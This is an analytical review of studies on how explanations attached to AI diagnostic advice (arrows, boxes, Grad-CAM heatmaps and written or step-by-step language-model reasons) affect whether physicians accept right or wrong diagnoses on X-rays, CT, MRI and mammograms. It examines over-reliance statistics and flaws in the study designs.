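*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada. Physicians in the second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was always correct. Four of the X-rays, chosen at random, were meant to have arrows pointing to the area that determined the diagnosis.

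The researchers also told some physicians that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr S. Johnson. The analysis covers six of the eight X-rays, because one was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

| Change in accuracy | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrows, compared with no arrows** | +3.41 points (p = 0.120) | +5.66 points (p = 0.042) |
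| **AI label, compared with human label** | +3.15 points (p = 0.155) | +4.22 points (p = 0.129) |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Only the effect of the arrows on the non-radiologists met that standard. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives 5.66% and 3.41% as the advantage of AI-labelled advice over human-labelled advice, but these figures are the effects of the arrows.

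These results are only weak evidence that arrows help other physicians but not radiologists. The effects on the two groups differ by 2.25 points, and by a rough calculation chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they reached 94.6% with arrows and the AI label. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help them considerably.

In the combined analysis, arrows multiplied the odds of an accurate answer by 2.30 when the advice carried the human label. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) For advice with the AI label, the implied factor was only 2.30 × 0.57 = 1.31. The difference between the two factors could be due to chance (p = 0.139), but 2.30 is still an estimate only for advice with the human label.

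### Why correct advice cannot test verification

The physicians gave their final diagnosis by agreeing with the advice, agreeing with a slight modification, or disagreeing and proposing another diagnosis. The advice was always correct, so the researchers counted agreement as accurate and disagreement as inaccurate. A physician could therefore have scored 100% by agreeing every time without looking at the X-rays.

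Arrows could raise this score in two ways. They might guide a doctor to a faint rib fracture that she had missed, so that she agrees because she can now see it. Or they might make the advice look more thorough and so persuade her to agree without seeing the fracture. Her score would be the same either way. If the advice were wrong, a doctor who relies on what she sees could look where the arrow points, find no fracture and reject the diagnosis, while a doctor persuaded by the appearance of thoroughness would accept it. This experiment gave only correct advice, so of the four possible outcomes of AI advice, it could produce only correct acceptance and under-reliance.

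Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal case and worried that a few errors among eight X-rays would make the physicians dismiss the adviser as incompetent. They acknowledge that their participants would probably have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in their earlier experiment often did.

The eight cases come from that experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). It included 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians, and none of the X-rays had arrows. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, and the other physicians were 38 points less accurate.

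Individual physicians differed widely. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians. Radiologists therefore rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses, and the other physicians about 38%. No characteristic the researchers measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The scoring was generous, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct even if the physician's own alternative was wrong.

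### Boxes and example X-rays with right and wrong advice

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues combined marked regions with wrong advice in an experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were residents, so the results mainly concern doctors in training. Two of each physician's eight cases, chosen at random, came with wrong advice.

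One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the proposed disease, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Physicians opened the X-ray first, called up the advice when they were ready, and then accepted, modified or rejected it. They did not submit a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so there is no way to tell physicians who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it.

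| | With boxes | With example X-rays | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | 92.8% correct (541 of 583) | 85.3% correct (617 of 723) | +7.5 points | below 0.001 |
| **Wrong advice** | 23.6% correct (45 of 191) | 26.1% correct (62 of 238) | −2.5 points | 0.39 |

The p-values come from a statistical model that allows for differences between physicians, and they are corrected for the number of tests. A further test found that the effect of the explanation depended on whether the advice was right (p = 0.01). The result would be the same if boxes only made physicians accept all advice more readily, so it does not show that boxes helped them tell right advice from wrong.

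*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which discusses explanations from language models, states as a general rule that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but do not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. These results fit that rule, but the experiment by Prinster and colleagues only weakly supports the part about telling right advice from wrong, because it compares two kinds of explanation and has few readings with wrong advice.

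The results for each patient suggest that boxes guided physicians when the advice was right. Accuracy for a rib fracture was 64% with boxes and 46% with example X-rays. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges up into the chest, it was 97% with boxes and 80% with examples. Both conditions are easy to overlook, the hernia because it lies behind the heart. Without these two patients, overall accuracy would be 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with examples, so they account for about half of the boxes' advantage.

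When the advice was wrong, physicians did worse with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and better on the other four. The largest drop was on a healthy patient's X-ray with a false diagnosis of pneumonia, where 6 of 28 physicians answered correctly with a box, compared with 11 of 28 with an example X-ray. A box may well make a false alarm harder to dismiss, but a difference of five physicians is little evidence of that.

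### Expertise and the AI's stated confidence

Each piece of advice came with a randomly chosen confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes over example X-rays depended on both the stated confidence and the physician's specialty (p = 0.04). Non-radiologists did better with boxes only when the confidence was at least 80%, and their odds of a correct diagnosis were then about five times as high. Radiologists did clearly better with boxes only when the confidence was below 80%, and their odds were then about three times as high.

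Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists particularly distrusted example X-rays shown with low confidence. This is plausible, but the researchers also drew tighter boxes for high-confidence advice and chose subtler examples for low-confidence advice, to imitate a good AI system. Non-radiologists may have needed a tight box to recognise the abnormality, whatever the stated confidence. Radiologists may have managed with a looser box but found a subtle example of little use.

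The reported breakdown covers only right advice, so it is unclear whether the precise, confident boxes that helped non-radiologists most would also mislead them most when the advice is wrong. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with a difference of 0.39 points among non-radiologists. Neither the ratings nor the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses differed measurably between boxes and example X-rays, so a hospital that relied only on its doctors' opinions could have missed the effect on accuracy.

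### Simple trust

Prinster and colleagues attribute the effect of boxes partly to "simple trust", which they measure by how fast a physician agrees or disagrees with the AI. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero. Scores were 1.32 higher with boxes than with example X-rays (p = 0.048). The increase was almost the same for right advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32).

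The idea comes from a philosophical debate about whether doctors can trust a machine. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, argue that they can, if we don't assume that trust exists only between people. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), they define simple trust as a physician's willingness to rely on a medical AI without seeking or processing further information about its capabilities. *Data over dialogue* objects that this is only reliance, because it lacks the feelings and expectations that trust involves. For a doctor checking a diagnosis, whether this is called trust or reliance matters less than whether a quick decision is a good sign that she has skipped the check.

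Prinster and colleagues describe their measure of simple trust as roughly "reliance without verification", but it is not a very good sign of that. A box around a collapsed lung can let a radiologist verify the diagnosis in two seconds. Another radiologist might search the whole X-ray for 20 seconds, find nothing, and accept the AI's diagnosis anyway. She would get a lower score for simple trust because she took longer, although she relied on the AI more blindly.

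The score can also rise without any change in diagnoses, because it depends on how quickly physicians answer. In a simplified version, agreement counts as 100, disagreement counts as −100, and the researchers divide by the time taken. If 75% of physicians agree with wrong advice and 25% disagree, whichever explanation they see, the average before dividing is 50. If they all take 23.5 seconds, the average time with example X-rays and wrong advice, the score is 2.1 per second. If they all take 19.6 seconds, the average with boxes and wrong advice, it is 2.6. Faster reading could therefore explain part of the measured increase.

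Physicians who saw boxes spent only slightly longer on wrong advice (19.6 seconds) than on right advice (19.0 seconds). *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a summary by the Radiological Society of North America, opens with the warning that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. The accuracy figures support extending this warning to both kinds of explanation, since about three quarters of diagnoses after wrong advice were wrong with either kind. Not all of these errors were cases of over-reliance, because a physician who rejected the advice but chose another wrong diagnosis also counted as inaccurate.

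### Average accuracy with a better or worse AI

The researchers made the advice right in three quarters of cases. To estimate what would happen with a different AI, one can weight the two accuracy figures by the share of cases p in which the AI is right:

$$\text{Accuracy with boxes}=92.8\%\times p+23.6\%\times(1-p)$$

| Accuracy of the AI | Physicians with boxes | Physicians with example X-rays | Advantage of boxes |
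|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 89.3% | 82.3% | 7.0 points |
| **60%** | 65.1% | 61.6% | 3.5 points |

With the 95% accurate AI, boxes would prevent about 71 errors per 1,000 patients when the advice was right and add about one when it was wrong. With the 60% accurate AI, they would prevent 45 and add ten. On these figures, boxes prevent more errors than they add as long as the AI is right more than 25% of the time. A hospital could reasonably prefer them to example X-rays on this basis, even if they didn't help doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

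However, if we treat every reading as independent, the true effect of boxes when the advice is wrong could plausibly be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6. A loss of 11 points would barely reduce the advantage of boxes with the 95% accurate AI, leaving it at 6.6 points, but would remove almost all of it with the 60% accurate AI.

The calculation also assumes that physicians would treat both AIs alike. Prinster and colleagues told the physicians that the AI performed about as well as experts, but physicians who saw it fail in four cases out of ten would probably become more sceptical. With the 95% accurate AI, physicians shown boxes would do worse than if they had accepted all its diagnoses.

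### What a group without explanations would have added

All of these comparisons are between boxes and example X-rays. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation. If physicians given the advice alone had scored 92.8% when it was right and 23.6% when it was wrong, boxes would have had no effect and the example X-rays would have made physicians reject more correct diagnoses. If they had scored 88% and 40%, both kinds of explanation would have made physicians worse at handling wrong advice.

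When the advice was right, arrows in the 2023 experiment increased agreement compared with the same advice unmarked. This partly fills the gap, and boxes probably have some benefit of their own too. For wrong advice, the nearest comparison is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Five radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan for a possible lung lesion. They read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first unaided and then with invented AI results. The results were wrong for 12 patients, and in the last session a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI result was "abnormal".

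| Wrong AI result | Errors unaided | Errors with the result alone | Errors with the result and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Normal" for four patients with cancer** | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| **"Abnormal" for eight patients without cancer** | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made many more errors when shown wrong AI results than when reading the same X-rays unaided, which is good evidence that the advice misled them. The evidence that boxes protected them is much weaker. Their error rate fell significantly in the session with boxes, from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), but the four X-rays in this comparison had no box on them, because the AI result was "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort that they could spend on the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, since the session with boxes always came last.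 The difference also amounts to only two or three of 20 readings.

The false alarms are a better test of whether marked regions help radiologists catch a mistake, because the radiologists could inspect the box and find no lesion in it. With boxes, their error rate on false alarms was only 5.5 points lower than without them, or about two of 40 readings, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.19). In another session without boxes, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be kept in the patient's file, and the error rate on false alarms was again 80.5%.

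## Heatmaps compared with written explanations on medical images

Boxes, arrows and heatmaps mark a place on an image, but the doctor has to work out what is there. A written explanation can name the abnormality and connect it to the diagnosis, which seems to give the doctor more to check. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) argued for written explanations in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, objecting that heatmaps convey limited information and encourage doctors to see what they already expect.

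Several of the same researchers later tested the idea on clinicians, and the result counted against it. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues found in *Fool Me Once?* (2024) that clinicians accepted wrong advice more often with a written explanation than with a heatmap.

### One AI presented as four

The 85 participants ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, and most came from the United Kingdom and Romania. All had passed a short test on chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. The researchers wanted people who could read an X-ray well enough to disagree with an AI but would still pay attention to its output.

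Each participant read 80 X-rays, each with some information about the patient. For each one, the AI named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Twenty X-rays came with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The advice was wrong for 30% of the X-rays, or about six in each set of 20.

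The researchers told participants that each set came from a different AI, but the same DenseNet network produced all the advice. They assigned the X-rays so that each one appeared equally often in every condition. The heatmaps came from the network's last grid of 7 by 7 cells, so they were very coarse.

A second part of the model, trained on passages from radiology reports, generated the explanations from the image features and the diagnosis the network had already made. A wrong diagnosis would therefore tend to come with an explanation that supported it. The Hyderabad team suspected that heatmaps from vision-language models had a similar problem.

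### Scoring the explanation separately from the advice

Explanations need to be scored separately from diagnoses, as one X-ray from the study shows. The AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, yet radiologists rated its explanations highly. Bleeding appears on an X-ray as hazy white areas, but so do infection and fluid, so an explanation can correctly point to haze that has another cause.

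Three experienced radiologists scored the explanations. They first judged whether the AI's finding was present on each of 160 X-rays, and the majority view decided whether the advice was right, with "maybe present" counted as right. They then rated the heatmap, the text and the two together from 1 to 7. Radiologists who agreed with the advice rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it, while those who disagreed rated how correctly it picked out findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. The researchers averaged the three ratings and selected 80 X-rays whose scores were spread as evenly as possible.

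Kayser and colleagues call this score explanation correctness. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the radiologists could not tell what evidence the model had used. The researchers also distinguish it from plausibility, but the difference is slight for heatmaps. Unlike a sentence about an X-ray, which can be true or false, a heatmap contains only a location, so rating its correctness largely means judging whether that location looks reasonable.

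The scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, are also less reliable than they look. The radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present (pairwise kappas of 0.45 to 0.50), even though the researchers had removed X-rays on which one radiologist answered "not present" and another "definitely present". Heatmaps generally scored higher than texts, perhaps because a text contains more details that can be wrong, so a score of 5 means something different for a heatmap than for a text.

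### Accuracy and over-reliance in the four conditions

Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so neither the heatmap nor the text made a clear difference compared with the advice alone.

When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both (p < 0.05 for each). An inaccurate answer on these X-rays means accepting a finding that isn't there, so these are differences in over-reliance. Each condition had about 510 readings with wrong advice, so 6.2 points is about 32 readings. Across all wrong advice, the researchers report significant differences only between text and the two conditions that included a heatmap. They report a significant difference between text and advice alone only where the text had a high score.

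Participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of readings with text and in 63.8%, on average, in the other three conditions. Someone who made no mistakes would have agreed in 70%. Participants therefore did not agree too often overall, but they accepted some wrong diagnoses and rejected even more correct ones. Text made them more likely to agree, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

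Participants liked the text best and the heatmap least, ranking it slightly below no explanation. They guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were identical. This distrust probably accounts for part of the heatmap's advantage when the AI's advice was wrong, because a clinician who trusts an AI less will reject more of its diagnoses, both right and wrong.

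### Good and poor explanations with right and wrong advice

To find out whether participants were also responding to the content of the explanations, Kayser and colleagues grouped the explanations by whether they scored above or below the middle score and whether the advice was correct. They published one example X-ray for each group.

| | High-scoring explanation | Low-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|
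| **Right advice** | "Convincing" (pneumonia) | "Confusing" (aspiration) |
| **Wrong advice** | "Misleading" (alveolar haemorrhage) | "Revealing" (atelectasis) |

**Right advice with a good explanation.** If the patient with the suspected haemorrhage had really been bleeding, the advice would have been right, and a good explanation would have led the clinician to a real sign of the bleeding. When participants judged a finding to be present, they were more likely to choose "definitely" over "maybe" in this category than in any other. In the published example, a case of pneumonia, accuracy was generally high, and it was highest with text.

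When the AI's advice is right but its explanation is poor, a clinician who checks the explanation might reject a correct diagnosis. For example, the AI might correctly diagnose bleeding while the heatmap marks a shoulder or the text places the haze in the wrong lung. This happened with the published case of aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), where participants did worse with the explanations than with the advice alone. When correct advice came with a poor explanation, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points higher than with text and heatmaps together. The researchers attribute this to people's willingness to agree with a text even when it is poor, so the result hardly supports using text to check a diagnosis.

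**Wrong advice with a convincing explanation.** The real haemorrhage X-ray belongs in this category, because its explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI. Across the whole category, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong advice than no explanation did. Even a careful reader might look for the haze that the text described, find it, and conclude that the AI was right. To reject the advice, she would have to consider what else could cause the haze, and confirming that it exists doesn't help her do that.

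If the haemorrhage heatmap had marked the air outside the patient's body, the same wrong advice would have been easier to reject. In the published example, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and poor explanations helped participants notice. Some evidence suggests that heatmaps in particular work this way. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. Their ratings showed no such pattern for written explanations, alone or combined with heatmaps. These ratings are participants' opinions of what helped them, which is weaker evidence than a change in their answers.

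A good explanation of correct advice and a poor explanation of wrong advice both push the clinician towards the correct answer. The accuracy column in the next table covers only these two cases. Its values are calculated from the published accuracy of 76.5% for text explanations and the differences from it.

| | Accuracy when explanation matched advice | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
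|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice only** | 77.3% | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| **Heatmap** | 79.1% | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| **Text** | 76.5% | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| **Heatmap and text** | 83.6% | 2.05 | 43.1 |

The combination did best by a clear margin, and its advantage remained significant after correction for multiple tests, unlike some of the other effects. The heatmap alone improved accuracy by only 1.8 points over advice alone, even when it pointed the right way. When the explanation and advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps (p < 0.05) and by 3.9 points with the combination (p = 0.06).

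These comparisons are less reliable than those for wrong advice as a whole. An X-ray's heatmap could score above the middle while its text scored below, so each row of the accuracy column covers a somewhat different set of X-rays. This matters because the X-rays varied much more in difficulty than the participants did in skill. The two categories of wrong advice also together cover only 24 X-rays.

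A clinician doesn't know whether the AI's advice is correct when she sees its explanation. If she lets the explanation's apparent quality sway her, she benefits only when a good explanation comes with correct advice or a poor one with wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues note that explanations for wrong advice generally scored much lower, which is encouraging. But they chose the X-rays to give an even spread of scores, so their experiment doesn't measure how often the quality of a hospital's heatmaps would match the advice.

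### The Munich experiment with step-by-step reasons

A more recent experiment seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in April 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The experiment had no heatmaps, so it cannot show whether text is better than a heatmap, but it is a good test of whether written reasons help.

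Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 patients from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A control group of 24 radiologists had no AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images. One group of 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a group of 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a group of 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The version of GPT-4 dated from February 2024 and was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

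Radiologists given step-by-step reasons by the AI were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). *Fool Me Once?* mostly compares advice that includes an explanation with advice that doesn't. The equivalent comparison among these radiologists is between step-by-step reasons and a brief diagnosis, and those given the reasons were 7.2 points more accurate (0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.04). After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the difference was about the same size but no longer significant (p = 0.08).

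GPT-4's advice was also slightly better when it had to reason step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave a brief diagnosis. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Each range covers cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it contained errors. Step-by-step reasons with a wrong diagnosis have only one figure because those reasons always contained errors.

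| | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief diagnosis** | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| **Step-by-step reasons** | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |
| **List of five diagnoses (first on the list)** | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a brief diagnosis. The benefit of step-by-step reasons came from cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis in about 74% of all readings with step-by-step reasons and 67% with a brief diagnosis (calculated from the published rates). That difference is as large as the entire 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasons.

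Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, and LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release about the study, repeats the claim. The claim holds only in comparison with the list of five. Even that comparison is less certain because GPT-4 erred on partly different cases in each format, and some errors may have been harder to spot than others. The press release also warns that brief answers can encourage misplaced trust, but radiologists in the study rejected wrong brief answers at least as often as wrong answers with step-by-step reasons.

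Radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasons contained errors (94.0%) than when the reasons were correct (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasons closely, the errors should have made them doubt the diagnosis. The errors may have been minor, but these figures provide no evidence that the radiologists used the reasons to test the diagnosis.

The statistical checks gave mixed results. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. They argue that this restriction excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. A second analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasons over a brief diagnosis (p = 0.016). This is consistent with radiologists accepting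 correct diagnoses more readily.

### Why written reasons misled in one study and helped in the other

The two results conflict less than they appear to. In both experiments, text made people more willing to accept the AI's advice in at least some cases, and neither shows that text alone helped them reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, too, written explanations improved only the acceptance of correct advice, which rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off, and language-model explanations of skin lesions raise the same concern.

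Convincing texts clearly increased over-reliance in the chest X-ray experiment, but step-by-step reasons did not in Munich. The experiments differed in several ways that might explain the different results.

| | Kayser and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Readers** | Students and doctors, none of them specialist radiologists | Radiologists |
| **Task** | Decide whether the AI's finding is present | Name the disease |
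| **Material** | Chest X-ray with patient information | CT or MRI with a case description |
| **Written reason** | Text in the style of a radiology report | About 189 words of step-by-step reasoning |
| **AI accuracy** | 70%, fixed by the researchers | 80% with step-by-step reasons |

The radiologists' training may explain this, since a radiologist who knows several causes of haze is harder to persuade that it must be blood. This is a guess, because neither experiment compared specialists with non-specialists on the same cases.

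The task may matter more. One of the Munich cases was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed eye that had been blind for years. The case description already mentioned a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver and disease in the spine. GPT-4's reasons repeated these facts and linked them to a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A radiologist could confirm the facts by rereading the description, without interpreting the scan herself. She might not have thought of a disease that explained them all, and the AI supplied one. (The list of five diagnoses for this patient did not include melanoma.)

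The clinicians with the haemorrhage X-ray were much less able to check the diagnosis. The AI had already named the disease, so the text could not help them think of it. They needed to decide whether a faint shadow was blood or something else, and had to rely on their own reading of the image to do so. Written reasons therefore seem most useful when the reader can easily check the facts but might not think of the diagnosis.

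The explanations also differed in quality, though the difference is hard to measure. Kayser and colleagues deliberately included many poor explanations, while Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4's output as it came. Neither experiment used a recent model. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they may give more persuasive reasons for the mistakes that remain.

### What text can state and what a heatmap lets a reader check

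The chest X-ray model learned to write explanations from reports that described a finding's location, size, severity and certainty, and mentioned other possible diagnoses. A heatmap shows only the location and, very roughly, the size. For the haemorrhage X-ray, a written explanation could have described hazy areas that might represent bleeding or fluid. The mention of fluid, which a heatmap could not have conveyed, would have given the clinician the alternative she needed to reject the advice.

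A written explanation may also give reasons that had no influence on the diagnosis, whereas Grad-CAM at least derives its map from the network's own calculations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six language models on 150 medical exam questions by removing the clinical details that the models cited in their explanations. Only 23.3% of the cited details were necessary to the answer. This figure may understate how many details influenced the answer, since a model can use other clues when one is removed, but it is a good reason not to treat a list of symptoms as a record of how the model reached its diagnosis.

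A heatmap marks where the evidence for the diagnosis is supposed to lie, so a reader can check the location at a glance. She can see whether it is in the lung, and then whether anything there looks abnormal. A phrase such as "opacity at the left base" also gives a location, but she has to read it, find the left base and look, and she may take it on trust instead. This would explain why poor heatmaps made participants more sceptical than poor texts did. Checking the location can expose evidence in a clearly wrong place, but the haemorrhage explanations could pass this check and still support the wrong disease.

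Showing both formats lets the reader compare them. If the text describes the left lung and the heatmap marks the right, at least one is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, cites earlier research that found people were more likely to question an AI when its text and visual explanation conflicted. That research also found that misleading visuals often persuaded people more than errors in text did, and that together they could be doubly misleading. Such conflicts may explain why the combination did so well on the chest X-rays, but Kayser and colleagues did not analyse them separately.

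Clinicians would probably welcome a combination of heatmap and written explanation. In the survey by Wagner and Schlippe, participants rated a bounding box with a written report above every other format, although half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across all formats. But when the text and heatmap agree, a clinician should not count them as two independent opinions. In the chest X-ray experiment, both came from the same network's analysis of the image, so a single error could produce a matching heatmap and text.

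## Heatmaps shown with wrong predictions in mammography and knee X-rays

In two experiments published in 2026, participants saw Grad-CAM heatmaps alongside predictions that were often wrong. In one, breast radiologists followed wrong advice half as often when they also had heatmaps, a better result than in any of the chest X-ray experiments. In the other, students labelled knee X-rays, and the researchers counted how often the AI's output led them to change right answers to wrong ones, and the reverse.

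### Mammograms with altered advice

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested six breast radiologists at one centre, two each with low, medium and high experience. Between March and June 2024, each radiologist read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, first unaided, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

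The AI's recommendations resembled BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for reporting breast images, on which 2 means benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 very likely to be cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible, and did not tell the radiologists.

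The researchers measured the effect of the altered advice in two ways. In 180 readings, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding, and the researchers counted how often she followed it (automation bias). In another 180, she read the images before seeing the advice, and they counted how often she changed a correct first impression to the wrong category, which they call anchoring-related revision bias.

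| | Followed wrong advice seen first | Revised a correct reading to match wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Low experience, AI only** | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| **Medium experience, AI only** | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| **High experience, AI only** | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| **All six, AI only** | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| **All six, AI and heatmap** | 17.8% | 17.2% |

(The row for medium experience is calculated from the other figures.)

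On both measures combined, wrong advice misled the radiologists in 126 of 360 readings with the AI alone and in 63 with heatmaps. After adjustment, the odds of following wrong advice seen first were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The unadjusted counts give 0.38, so the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the analysis, but it is large either way.

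The radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's advice were misled almost as often as those who saw the advice first. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists read unaided and record their impression before consulting the AI. This makes disagreements visible, but judging by their own figures, it seems to do little to stop a radiologist from abandoning a correct reading.

On the 140 examinations with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, or about 33 more correct answers in 840 readings. The AI presumably made some mistakes on these examinations, so the gain only roughly measures the benefit of correct advice. The gain is also between the first round and the third, so it combines the effects of the recommendation, the heatmap and practice.

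### Other reasons for fewer errors in the third round

The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after they had read every examination twice and each had seen about 60 altered AI recommendations in the second round. Nobody had told them about the alterations, but a specialist who keeps finding the AI one category off will probably come to trust it less. The researchers left at least a month between rounds, which would have weakened the radiologists' memory of individual images but not necessarily their opinion of the AI.

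A third round with the AI alone might therefore have reduced the errors too. If half the radiologists had used heatmaps in the second round and the other half in the third, growing distrust would have affected both conditions about equally. General distrust would also make radiologists reject correct advice more often. Comparing the second and third rounds on the 140 unaltered examinations would show whether this happened.

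An equally serious problem is that the researchers altered the AI's recommendation after the model had produced it, whereas a real error arises inside the model. Suppose the AI correctly put an irregular mass in category 4 and the researchers changed this to 3. Unless they also changed the heatmap, it still came from the correct assessment. A radiologist who looked at the red patch would notice the mass's irregular edge and put it in category 4. If the model itself had underrated the mass, its heatmap might have marked something else.

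In that case, the experiment shows that a heatmap from a correct assessment helps radiologists spot a wrong category printed beside it. This is much easier than catching an error that also affected the heatmap.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a less encouraging experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased AI models. The clinicians were right in 61.7% of cases when they saw only the predictions and in 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. This experiment is probably closer to a real failure, because the models themselves were biased.

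### Two radiologists at each level

Less experienced radiologists seemed to gain most from the heatmaps. Their rate of following wrong advice seen first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Wrong advice still misled the most experienced radiologists in about one altered case in six, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 12 percentage points to about three.

Each percentage for a single level comes from only 60 readings by two people. The original gap of 12 points is a difference of seven readings, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five, by a rough calculation that treats readings as independent. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the reduction was significant at every level (p < 0.01). A test that compares each radiologist's readings of the same examination can be more sensitive than the rough calculation, but it still covers only two people at each level, who may differ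 in temperament as much as in experience.

A larger experiment also suggests that experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, though it didn't test whether heatmaps help. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists BI-RADS suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the share of correctly rated mammograms fell when the suggestion was wrong, from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

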